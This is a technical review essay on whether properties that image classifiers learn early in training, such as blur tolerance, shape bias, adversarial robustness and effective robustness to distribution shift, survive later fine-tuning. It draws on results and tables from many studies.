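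The tolerance also depended on batch normalization. In a related experiment, a network that had trained on all the ordinary digits and on the negatives of nine classes recognised 97.7% of the negatives of the tenth class with batch normalization, and none without it.

Tolerating reversed brightness neither helps nor hurts a network in classifying ordinary digits. A network trained on both ordinary and reversed digits classifies ordinary ones as well as a network trained on those alone. Once the fine-tuned network gets nearly every digit right, its error is close to zero, so each gradient step changes its features very little. This may be why the tolerance lasted, though the experiment didn't test that explanation.

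### Blurred faces and blurred objects

Newborns see poorly, and their vision sharpens over the first year. Babies with dense cataracts miss this blurry period if surgery and artificial lenses give them sharp vision some months after birth. Many of them later have trouble recognising faces. In *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018) used a neural network to test whether early blur is useful. A network trained on blurred faces and then on progressively sharper ones still recognised blurred faces at the end. A network trained from sharp to blurred did well on blurred faces but badly on sharp ones.

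Jang and Tong (2021), in *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence*, tried the same with objects as well as faces. They trained one AlexNet on grayscale images to recognise 395 celebrities and another to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Both started with heavily blurred images, and the width of the blur, σ, fell from 8 pixels to 4, 2, 1 and finally 0. Each level lasted 100 epochs for faces and 10 for objects, with a constant learning rate (step size) of 0.01.

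The face network stayed accurate at every level of blur it had trained on, and its scores came close to those of human volunteers. The object network reached 19.2% accuracy on the blurriest pictures after its first stage of training. After the second stage, which used pictures that were still quite blurred, this had fallen to 0.37%, where guessing would give 0.1%. By the end of training, the network handled blur hardly better than a control trained only on sharp pictures. VGG-19, which has more layers and greater capacity, showed the same pattern.

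Jang and Tong also showed the networks striped patterns to find the stripe width that each unit responded to most strongly. In the face network, these widths changed between the first and second stages and then stayed the same. In the object network, they became smaller throughout training, most clearly in the second and third of its five convolutional layers. At the end, its first two layers still responded most strongly to slightly wider stripes than the control's did, but the higher layers differed little or not at all.

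Jang and Tong's explanation is that the face network had almost nothing left to learn. It was near its maximum accuracy by the second stage, whereas the object network could improve each time sharper pictures gave it new detail. They think learning to use that detail overwrote the representations that had worked for blurred images. The shift in preferences shows that the representation changed, but Jang and Tong did not train a new output layer to test whether the changed representation still distinguished blurred objects. The object network also processed about 2.6 times as many pictures at each level of blur, based on the paper's numbers, so it had more opportunity to forget.

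In one control, Jang and Tong gave the object network's training pictures the same average mix of coarse and fine patterns as the faces, but the network still lost its tolerance of blur. Networks trained to distinguish 116 breeds of dog, 52 species of bird, or just animate from inanimate things lost it too. The number of classes and the fineness of the distinctions therefore don't seem to matter much.

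### Sequential and mixed training

A network can lose what it learned from blurred images almost as soon as it starts training on sharper ones. In *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck (2021) trained a MobileNet on ImageNet pictures in five stages, the first four with progressively weaker blur and the last with none. Accuracy on the blurriest pictures rose during the first stage and dropped to 0% as soon as the second began.

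In a mixed version, half the pictures in each later stage were new and the rest came from the earlier, blurrier stages. This is a form of replay, which means continuing to train on some of the old data. The mixed network ended with 32% accuracy on the blurriest pictures, while a control trained only on unfiltered pictures scored 0%. But on unfiltered test pictures, the mixed network scored 51% and the control 60%.

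Avberšek and colleagues suspected that the sequentially trained network had suppressed the coarse information once finer detail made it redundant. They took this idea from work on other networks, but one of their own measurements gives it some support. They made 18 composite pictures, each combining the coarse content of one photograph with the fine detail of another, and examined which differences showed up in the activations. A middle layer of the sequentially trained network distinguished the composites by their coarse content, but its last layer did not. In the control, neither layer did. The evidence is limited by the small number of pictures, but it suggests that some effect of the early training survived in the middle of the network but did not reach the output.

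Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, compared the two methods on an easier task, with ImageNet pictures grouped into 16 categories such as dog and clock. For sequential training, they started an AlexNet on pictures blurred at σ = 4 pixels, reduced σ by one pixel every ten epochs, and used sharp pictures for the last 20 epochs. This network tolerated blur barely better than one trained only on sharp pictures. Mixed training, in which they blurred a random half of every batch, produced a network that recognised blurred pictures about as well as people did. Sequential training also raised shape bias less than mixed training did, and both networks had far less shape bias than one trained on Stylized-ImageNet.

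The mixed networks handle both blurred and sharp objects with one set of weights, so limited capacity does not explain why the sequential networks lost their tolerance for blur. Mixed training may also be the better model of human vision because, as Jang and Tong point out, adults see blur all the time, for instance whenever an object is much nearer or farther than the point they are looking at.

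### The developmental visual diet

The 2025 study with the strongest lasting effect altered more than sharpness. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, combined decades of measurements of human eyesight, from birth to age 25, into a schedule for altering training pictures. As the network "ages", the pictures become sharper, more colourful and richer in faint patterns. To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, they split each picture into wave patterns of different fineness and deleted every pattern whose strength fell below a threshold:

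T = P · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P is the strength of the picture's strongest pattern, t is the simulated age in months, and C is human contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants β and λ set how high the threshold starts and how fast it falls.

The networks were ResNet-50s trained on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, and their shape bias was measured on ordinary, sharp cue-conflict pictures. A control trained on unaltered photographs had a shape bias of 0.34. Shape bias was 0.70 with four simulated months per epoch, 0.83 with two, and 0.90 with one. The fastest schedule, four months per epoch, gave slightly better accuracy than the control, 65.0% against 63.0%. The schedules also differed in contrast settings, so speed may not account for all of the difference in shape bias.

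Under the middle schedule, shape bias was already high after ten epochs, at a simulated age of 20 months, and stayed fairly stable from then on. But contrast sensitivity matures slowly, so the network kept training on altered pictures long after that. Most of the run therefore shows shape bias lasting while the alterations faded, which is a weaker test than a separate stage of training on ordinary photographs. The fastest schedule may come closer to such a test. It reaches a simulated age of 25 years after 75 epochs, and Lu and colleagues report training all their models for 300 epochs. If the remaining 225 epochs used practically unaltered photographs, the final shape bias of 0.70 is strong evidence that the bias can last.

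Blur contributed little to the networks' shape bias, which reached 0.41 when they trained with only the blur schedule and 0.73 with only the contrast schedule. Lu and colleagues explain that strong coarse patterns carry an object's outline, whereas faint ones mostly carry texture. Blurring removes fine patterns but leaves the faint coarse ones in place.

The order of the pictures also mattered. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the simulated ages, so that the network was trained on the same alterations in random order, shape bias was lower from 20 months onwards. Mixing worked better in the blur experiments, but Yoshihara and colleagues mixed blurred and sharp pictures within every batch, whereas the shuffled schedule moved whole stages around in time. The measures also differed, and a network that classifies sharp pictures by shape can still fail on very blurred ones.

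### What might make a property last

In several of these cases, networks kept the early property when their first-stage features already suited the second dataset. After training at σ = 4, the face network did well on sharp faces it had never seen, while the object network did badly on sharp objects. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha (2025) found in *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development* that networks trained only on grayscale pictures also did well on colour ones. The benefits of early grayscale training persisted better after colour training than the benefits of early blur did after training on sharp pictures. As with the digits, fine-tuning may have changed little because there was little error left to correct.

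A competing cue in the second dataset would have the opposite effect, because the network could reduce its error by switching to it. Fine detail may have been such a cue for objects, as texture may have been for the Shape-ResNet. Jang and Tong came closest to testing this when they removed the finest patterns from all their object pictures. With the strictest filter, the network kept some tolerance of mild blur, but it still failed at σ = 4 and 8 and became worse at sharp pictures. Networks don't always switch to a competing cue. Lu and colleagues' networks kept judging mostly by shape even as the pictures improved and texture became available. None of these experiments varied only the usefulness of the competing cue, so its role is still a conjecture.

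Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha tested the learning rate more directly. They trained AlexNets on blurred ImageNet pictures for 50 epochs, then on sharp ones for another 50. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth or a hundredth for the second half improved accuracy on blurred pictures by at most six percentage points. Some of that was probably a general benefit of lower learning rates, because networks trained in the opposite order also improved slightly. Lowering the blur and the learning rate gradually rather than abruptly made little difference. Yoshihara and colleagues tried four initial learning rates and total lengths of 60, 90 and 120 epochs, and no combination clearly beat their original sequential network. But they lengthened both stages in proportion, so they did not test the length of the sharp stage by itself. The sudden drop Avberšek and colleagues saw suggests that a short second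 stage can be enough to overwrite earlier learning, at least at their high learning rate of 0.5.

Changes in the first layer cannot fully explain the loss of blur tolerance. Yoshihara and colleagues replaced AlexNet's first layer with fixed filters modelled on the brain's visual cortex. The effects of blur training hardly changed, and sequential training still did little for blur tolerance. In their networks trained on both blurred and sharp pictures, a blurred picture and its sharp original produced similar activations throughout the convolutional layers, whereas in networks trained only on sharp pictures the similarity declined from layer to layer. Blur tolerance therefore depends heavily on layers above the first. Freezing those layers after the blurred stage would test whether later changes to them cause the loss. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha suggest selective freezing as future work.

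A property that every class shares might also be harder for new data to overwrite than one tied to particular classes. In Hosseini and colleagues' nine-class experiment, tolerance of reversed brightness carried over to the tenth class. When Yoshihara and colleagues left the blurred pictures of one class out of mixed training, the network recognised only 19% of them, and when they left out those of half the classes, it recognised only 5%, about what guessing would give. So its tolerance of blur was largely limited to the classes it had seen blurred. But the two experiments used different pictures and networks, and Yoshihara and colleagues' network, AlexNet, lacks the batch normalization on which Hosseini and colleagues' result depended.

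## Adversarially trained image models after ordinary fine-tuning

Loss of robustness to adversarial examples is easier to measure than loss of tolerance to blur, because adversarial robustness has a sharper definition and networks without special training have almost none. How much blur tolerance a network keeps depends on how strongly the researcher blurs the test images and on what counts as tolerance.

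### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

An adversarial example is a picture altered very slightly to make a network misclassify it. The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of the alteration. With ε = 8/255, a common choice, each colour value of each pixel can change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly under every alteration within the budget. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on unaltered pictures.

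Researchers can't test every perturbation, so they search for harmful ones. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that increases the network's error, and brings the image back within the perturbation budget whenever it goes over. A better search might find a harmful perturbation that PGD missed, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

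Adversarial training runs such a search on every training picture and trains the network on the result:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x is an image, y is its label and L is the error. The inner maximum finds the perturbation that raises the error most for the current weights, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to lower that error. Setting ε = 0 gives ordinary training.

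*Adversarially robust transfer learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) compares two networks with the same architecture, one trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and the other adversarially trained. The ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 95.01% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%, while the adversarially trained one had 87.25% and 45.84%. Because ordinary training produced no robust accuracy, any that remains after ordinary fine-tuning must come from the earlier adversarial training.

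*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy model from earlier work to show why ordinary fine-tuning might undo adversarial training. Each picture has a label y, either +1 or −1, and d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. A single feature is nearly useless for predicting the label, but the sign of the features' average matches it with probability Φ(η√d), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With 10,000 features and η = 0.0233, that probability is 99%. Yet shifting every feature against the label by 0.0466, less than a twentieth of its standard deviation, moves all the means to the wrong side of zero and cuts accuracy to 1%. Adversarial training discourages reliance on such features, but ordinary fine-tuning encourages it again because they raise accuracy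 on unaltered pictures.

### Retraining the last layers or the whole network

Shafahi and colleagues first tested which parts of an adversarially trained network make it robust. They divided the network into 17 blocks, reset the last few to random values, and retrained only those on clean pictures from the same dataset. Robust accuracy rose slightly when they reset the last normalization block and the output layer, but dropped suddenly as they reset more blocks. This drop shows that the robustness comes mostly from the features below the output layer. It can't show that gradient steps overwrite robust features, because the reset itself erases whatever a block had learned.

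For the transfer experiments, they trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs like those of CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes, then trained it on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. In one version they froze everything except a new output layer. In the other they trained the new output layer alone for half of the 20,000 steps and then all the layers together, with an added penalty on changes to the features:

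L(z(x, θ), y; w) + λ · ‖z(x, θ) − z(x, θ*)‖

The vector z contains the activations just before the output layer, w is the output layer's weights, and θ* is the weights from adversarial training. A larger λ forces the new features to stay closer to the old ones. The smallest λ tested constrains the features so little that its row amounts to plain full fine-tuning.

| Source network | Layers trained on CIFAR-10 | λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
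|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Output layer | – | 83.05 | 0.00 |
| Adversarially trained | Output layer | – | 72.05 | 17.70 |
| Adversarially trained | All | 0.0000001 | 89.07 | 0.61 |
| Adversarially trained | All | 0.001 | 86.15 | 4.70 |
| Adversarially trained | All | 0.0025 | 81.90 | 15.42 |
| Adversarially trained | All | 0.005 | 79.35 | 17.61 |
| Adversarially trained | All | 0.01 | 77.73 | 17.55 |
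| Adversarially trained | All | 0.1 | 73.39 | 18.62 |

Full fine-tuning gained 17 points of clean accuracy over the frozen network but lost almost all the robustness. With the penalty at λ = 0.005, the network kept as much robust accuracy as the frozen one and gained 7.3 points of clean accuracy. The comparison is inexact because only the frozen networks also trained on randomly varied copies of the pictures. The penalty applies as soon as the features start to change, so it prevents a loss rather than reversing one. It compares the features only on clean pictures, so it was not obvious that it would keep them stable on perturbed ones.

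The penalty can be far weaker when the dataset stays the same. Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned the robust CIFAR-100 network on clean CIFAR-100 images with λ = 0.00001, a hundredth of the value at which most of the robustness disappeared on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy fell only from 22.76% to 21.83%. Like the face network that kept its tolerance of blur, this network already had features that suited the new training data.

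Even frozen features carry over only part of the robustness. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 59% on ImageNet and a robust accuracy of about 27% at ε = 5/255, so nearly half of its correct answers stayed correct under attack. With a new output layer for CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 88.33% and its robust accuracy was 22.66%, so only about a quarter of its correct answers stayed correct. Adversarial training directly on CIFAR-10 gave a robust accuracy of 53.11%.

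One of their results shows that PGD can overstate robustness. They trained a classifier with five hidden layers on top of a frozen ordinary ImageNet network and measured its robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 as 6.61% under PGD, but 0.00% under an attack with a different error function. They suspect that the classifier fitted its training data so perfectly that PGD had almost no gradient to follow. The deeper classifiers trained on top of the robust network stayed robust under both attacks.

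### Freezing the weights is not freezing the features

Many developers now fine-tune by freezing the pretrained weights and training a small number of added ones. In LoRA, for example, they train a low-rank matrix and add it to a frozen weight matrix. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested whether such methods preserve robustness. They used a Swin Transformer, an image network that processes pictures in patches, which had been adversarially trained on ImageNet. All the fine-tuning in this table used clean pictures. Caltech256 contains photographs of everyday objects.

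| What fine-tuning trained | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | Caltech256, clean | Caltech256, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 98.66 | 0.92 | 87.89 | 0.16 |
| Bias terms and output layer | 98.80 | 7.06 | 88.49 | 0.79 |
| LoRA and output layer | 98.49 | 13.51 | 87.24 | 1.49 |
| Small added layers (adapters) and output layer | 98.68 | 4.26 | 87.35 | 3.90 |
| Added inputs to each layer and output layer | 98.39 | 14.62 | 86.61 | 11.50 |
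| Output layer | 90.33 | 21.91 | 85.01 | 47.10 |

On Caltech256, training only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its sums, removed nearly all the robustness. Robustness evidently depends on how far the representation moves, and changing a few weights in the right places can move it a long way. Keeping the representation fixed lowered clean accuracy by about three points on Caltech256 and eight on CIFAR-10, where it also preserved much less robustness. A ViT, another patch-based network, was an exception to the pattern on CIFAR-10, where it kept slightly more robustness with LoRA (21.58%) than with a new output layer alone (19.87%).

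Hua and colleagues tested the networks against perturbations of 8/255, twice the 4/255 used in adversarial training, so some of the networks that scored near zero may still have been robust to smaller perturbations. But when perturbations are small, a network without adversarial training can also score above zero. Li and colleagues fine-tuned one such network, a ViT, and tested it on Caltech256 at 1/255. Its robust accuracy rose to about 25% by step 400, as it learned the new classes, then fell to about 10% while clean accuracy stayed high.

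LoRA leaves the original weights intact, so removing the added matrices restores the old representation exactly, including its robust features. Full fine-tuning leaves no such copy, and these robust accuracies don't show whether it overwrites the stable features or whether the new output layer just relies on fragile ones. In another measurement, Hua and colleagues froze a network and trained only its output layer, this time on adversarial examples, so that the layer would use whatever stable features the network had. On Caltech256, this gave a robust accuracy of 54.47% with the adversarially trained Swin and 0.60% with an ordinary one. Running the same test on the fully fine-tuned Swin could help answer the question by showing how close it had come to the ordinary network.

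Even adversarial fine-tuning can damage robust features. On Stanford Dogs (120 breeds), Hua and colleagues fine-tuned the whole robust Swin on adversarial examples, starting from a random output layer, and reached a robust accuracy of 24.79%. Training only the output layer on adversarial examples gave 45.45%. Tuning the whole model from that trained layer gave 45.57%, so full tuning no longer did harm but added almost nothing. This second stage also used a tenth of the learning rate, which may account for part of the difference from the 24.79% result. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports gains of similar size on the same dataset from starting with a trained output layer, 23.64 points at a budget of 4/255 and 11.70 at 8/255. A random output layer sends large and mostly useless corrections into the features below it, which can be shown precisely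 in a two-layer linear model.

Many recent comparisons of pretraining methods also use adversarial examples during fine-tuning. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers 40 pretrained networks and six datasets. Robust pretraining clearly did best when fine-tuning was limited to five epochs or to the output layer, but after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, networks with ordinary supervised pretraining did best. Long adversarial fine-tuning can apparently build robustness by itself, so a good final score in these comparisons is no evidence that the earlier robustness survived.

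Small sets of added weights, such as those LoRA trains, are less dependable for building robustness than for removing it. When Hua and colleagues used LoRA to train an ordinary Swin on adversarial examples, the model reached 47.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but training failed completely on Caltech256. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) also finds that LoRA falls further behind full adversarial training as datasets become more complex.

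### Why frozen features carry robustness over

*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022) proves that the robustness of the representation bounds the robustness of a linear output layer on top of it. The basic reason takes one line. Let w_y and w_j be the output layer's weights for the right class and a wrong one. The right class keeps the higher score on a perturbed picture whenever

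(w_y − w_j) · z(x) > ‖w_y − w_j‖ · ‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖

The left side is the margin by which the correct class wins on the clean image. The last factor is how far the perturbation moves the representation, and training a new output layer can't change it. But the new layer can still end up with small margins, and the representation may be less stable on new kinds of images than on the old ones. This would explain why frozen networks lose part of their robustness.

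In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026), researchers trained speech models once to keep all their layers stable, froze them, and adapted them to four tasks with clean recordings. Robust accuracy was on average 46.4 points higher than without the stabilization. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) connected adversarially pretrained image networks to a language model. Training for such systems usually updates the connecting layer and the language model but not the image network. The combined systems described and answered questions about perturbed pictures much better than systems built on earlier robust image networks, which had been kept close to the original CLIP so that they could replace it. Image networks adversarially trained only on ImageNet carried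 over much less robustness than those pretrained on web-scale images and captions.

A model can also adapt to a new task by using examples in its input, without changing any weights. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial pretraining makes a simplified transformer optimally robust on new tasks with the same kind of artificial data, whereas ordinary pretraining does not, even with unlimited data.

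### Robustness to noise and blur on new tasks

Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, asked the same question about the ImageNet-C corruptions, such as noise, blur and snow. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50, two ResNet-50s trained on altered pictures to resist corruptions, and a small Swin Transformer without such training. The new tasks were detecting objects, labeling every pixel of a scene, and classifying CIFAR-10 images. They measured the share of its score on clean pictures that each system lost on corrupted ones.

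The special training still helped when the networks were frozen. Noise lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's detection score by 36%, but it lowered the score of DeepAug+, the more robust of the two specially trained ones, by only 16%. The Swin's score fell by 18%. In pixel labeling, scores fell by 49% for the ordinary ResNet-50, 20% for DeepAug+ and 14% for the Swin.

After full fine-tuning, the specially trained ResNets still beat the ordinary one at detection and pixel labeling. The Swin lost the least on both tasks, although DeepAug+ had been the most robust of the four models on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-50 held up best, so the special training no longer helped there. Yamada and Otani argue that robustness from the architecture is safer, because gradient steps change the weights but not the architecture. That is plausible, but the Swin's advantage would then not be a retained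 feature. Training a Swin only on the new task would test the argument, because that model should have the same advantage.

In detection, a smaller learning rate reduced the percentage of the score lost to corruption, but it also lowered the scores on both clean and corrupted images. A system can therefore lose a smaller percentage of its score to corruption and still perform worse.

The same problem affects Yamada and Otani's test of adversarially trained networks, which measured robustness to corruptions, not adversarial examples. They fine-tuned four ResNet-50s that had trained with different budgets. The one with the smallest budget had been the most robust on ImageNet-C, but it lost the largest share of its score on both detection and pixel labeling. The networks with larger budgets lost smaller shares, though from lower clean scores. Yamada and Otani conclude that adversarial training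 doesn't help robustness transfer. The reversal shows more directly that the ranking on ImageNet-C didn't predict the ranking after fine-tuning.

### Transfer accuracy and robustness

The reputation of adversarially trained networks for transferring well rests largely on clean accuracy. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned robust and ordinary ImageNet networks on 12 datasets. After full fine-tuning, the robust networks were more accurate on CIFAR-10 (98.70% against 97.72%) and CIFAR-100 (89.22% against 86.20%), and they matched or slightly beat the ordinary ones on most of the other datasets.

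These scores are for unaltered images, and the fine-tuning rewarded only performance on such images. Features from adversarial training can be a good starting point for a new task even if the network then loses its robustness. Hua and colleagues' fully fine-tuned Swin had almost the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 98.66%, but its robust accuracy was 0.92%.

The networks that transferred best were not always very robust before fine-tuning. Salman and colleagues chose the perturbation budget for adversarial training separately for each dataset. This budget limited the overall size of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel. The best budgets were 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but budgets about a tenth as large tended to work better for the other ten datasets.

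## Large pretrained image models fine-tuned on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Accuracy on photographs from a new source is harder to interpret than adversarial robustness, because in nearly every network it rises with accuracy on the original test set. A pretrained model that does well on new photographs may just be a better classifier overall. Researchers therefore compare its score with the score expected of ordinary networks that are equally accurate on the original test set, and call the difference effective robustness. Large pretrained models often show effective robustness partway through fine-tuning and lose most or all of it by the end, even when their features stay frozen.

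### The linear trend and the distance above it

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) argue in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that a measure of robustness has to control for ordinary accuracy. In their example, one model scores 80% on a standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly better on the shifted pictures, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with only five for the first.

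They tested 204 ImageNet models, 78 of them standard networks trained only on ImageNet. One of the shifted test sets was ImageNetV2, whose creators repeated ImageNet's original collection procedure. All 78 standard networks did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set, and their original accuracy predicted their new accuracy almost perfectly. The relation is linear when both accuracies are on the logit scale, logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

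Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, give the fitted line for ImageNet and ImageNetV2:

logit(predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy) = 0.9225 · logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 0.4896

If β(x) is the predicted accuracy for a model that scores x on the in-distribution test set, the effective robustness of model f is

ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f))

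An ImageNet accuracy of 75% has a logit of 1.099. The line maps this to a logit of 0.524, which corresponds to an ImageNetV2 accuracy of 62.8%, so a model that scores 66% on ImageNetV2 has 3.2 points of effective robustness. If further training raises the model's ImageNet accuracy to 85%, its predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy becomes 75.2%. If it scores exactly that, it has lost its advantage over ordinary networks of the same ImageNet accuracy and its effective robustness is zero, even though its ImageNetV2 score has risen by 9.2 points.

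Few models have such an advantage. Among the more accurate models that Taori and colleagues tested, the main exceptions were trained on far more data than ImageNet. A network trained on 11,000 classes of pictures had an advantage of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures had an advantage of 1.5 points. But extra data did not guarantee an advantage, since one network trained on 300 million pictures had −0.23 points.

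### The rise and fall during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every epoch of fine-tuning. They took six networks pretrained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to a wide ResNet-50, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. The shifted test set was CIFAR-10.1, a replication of CIFAR-10's test set. They also used Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are large ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, the broader ImageNet-21k, or JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images. They fine-tuned these on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet by training a new output layer on frozen features.

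Effective robustness started near zero, peaked in the middle of fine-tuning and then faded, while accuracy on both the original and the shifted test set kept rising. Control networks that started from random weights never showed significant effective robustness. The peak was generally higher for larger networks and for larger and more varied pretraining data. Every comparison model misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test pictures. At its peak effective robustness, the largest BiT model classified 237 of these correctly, about a tenth.

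The peak is partly due to how effective robustness is measured. A perfectly robust model, equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, would have 5.4 points of effective robustness at 20% accuracy, 12.9 at 60% and 4.7 at 95%, because the line from which effective robustness is measured comes close to equal accuracy at both ends. Andreassen and colleagues therefore also divided effective robustness by this maximum. This share mostly declined slowly throughout fine-tuning, so the early rise is not evidence that the models were becoming more robust, but they did lose robustness later.

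How much effective robustness remained after fine-tuning depended on the test set. The largest BiT model pretrained on JFT lost all but about one point of it on ImageNetV2, but clearly kept some on ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, and on ImageNet-R, which has paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions. Andreassen and colleagues could not explain the difference. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also reports that CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet kept significant effective robustness across five shifted test sets, though less than before.

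Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, offer an explanation. They prove that when logistic regression starts from weights w_init and trains until its error stops falling, it ends at

ŵ = w_ref + (the part of w_init at right angles to all the training inputs)

Here w_ref depends only on the fine-tuning data. Gradient steps can move the weights only along directions that occur in that data, so pretraining has a lasting influence only on inputs that contain directions absent from it. For the same reason, fine-tuning on dataset B does not overwrite a feature that never occurs in B.

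Their experiments with full networks fit this. In one, they tinted ImageNet pictures so that the tint predicted the class in training but not in testing. Pretrained models had almost no effective robustness to this change, in which the test pictures contained nothing new. The models had much more when the test pictures were upside down or had random tints that never occurred in training. Of 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet, none had more than 1.8 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, whose pictures closely resemble ImageNet's, but some had much more on sketches. On ImageNet-R, the pretrained models' advantage was much larger on pictures that looked unlike ImageNet's than on similar ones.

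A model's score on one shifted test set may therefore be a poor guide to its score on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) also found no clear pattern in how language models' scores on different shifted test sets were related, after correcting for in-domain performance.

### An extra round of ImageNet training, and replay

One comparison by Andreassen and colleagues resembles a design that tests a model before and after training on a second dataset, alongside a control. They took BiT models pretrained on ImageNet-21k and versions of the same models further trained on standard ImageNet, then trained new CIFAR-10 output layers on both. The extra ImageNet training lowered peak effective robustness by about one percentage point. Since the features stayed frozen during the CIFAR-10 training, the difference must come from how the ImageNet training changed them.

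BiT models pretrained only on standard ImageNet can serve as the control. In the two larger sizes, they had the lowest peaks, so the models fine-tuned on ImageNet after ImageNet-21k pretraining had kept part of the benefit of ImageNet-21k. In the smallest size, the control had the highest peak. Even in the larger sizes, a lower peak after the ImageNet step doesn't prove that the step overwrote anything. If it only weakened some features relative to others, a new output layer would probably also rely on them less.

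Andreassen and colleagues tested whether models lose effective robustness because they forget their pretraining data, by replaying that data during fine-tuning. They used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. When they fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 alone, its ImageNet accuracy had fallen from 69% to 39% by the time the model reached 92% on CIFAR-10. When they mixed ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning, with a separate output layer for each dataset, the model still scored 63% on ImageNet at the end. But its effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 disappeared as it had without replay, even with 100 batches of ImageNet pictures for every batch from CIFAR-10.

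Effective robustness disappeared even though replay prevented most of the catastrophic forgetting, so forgetting was probably not the cause. Replay also did not directly constrain the new CIFAR-10 output layer, which could still learn to rely on patterns that are less dependable in CIFAR-10.1. To partly constrain the output layer, Andreassen and colleagues then kept a BiT model's ImageNet output layer, matched its classes to those of CIFAR-10, and trained that layer on both datasets. In another version, they trained it on CIFAR-10 alone but penalised changes to its pretrained weights. Neither version combined high effective robustness with high accuracy. The features were frozen in both versions, so the model could not have lost its effective robustness by forgetting them.

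### Losing effective robustness with the features untouched

Freezing the features preserved much of a network's robustness in the adversarial experiments, but it does not do the same for effective robustness. When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned the six ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10, effective robustness was about the same whether they trained all the weights or only the last layer. Li and colleagues compared seven fine-tuning methods and found that training only the output layer gave the lowest average out-of-distribution robustness (61%), while full fine-tuning gave the highest (73%).

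CLIP's original output layer consists of the representations of captions such as "a photo of a lemon". In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, OpenAI's researchers froze the image features and fitted a new linear output layer to ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly, and effective robustness almost vanished. Another output layer, fitted to just 16 pictures per class, matched the original one on ImageNet but was less robust. Both versions used the same features, so the loss of robustness must come from the output layer.

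*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) gives scores for several versions of the same CLIP model. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these scores using the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted.

| Version of CLIP | Image features | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | original | 76.6 | 70.5 | 64.7 | 5.8 |
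| New output layer | original | 85.2 | 75.8 | 75.5 | 0.3 |
| Average of new and original output layers | original | 83.7 | 76.3 | 73.5 | 2.8 |
| All weights fine-tuned | changed | 86.2 | 76.8 | 76.9 | −0.1 |
| Average of all weights before and after | changed | 86.8 | 79.5 | 77.7 | 1.8 |

The new output layer cut CLIP's effective robustness from 5.8 points to 0.3. Averaging its weights with the original layer's restored 2.5 points and raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 by half a point. Neither step changed the features, so the loss is a case of suppression. Whatever gave CLIP its advantage was still in the representation, but the new layer made less use of it.

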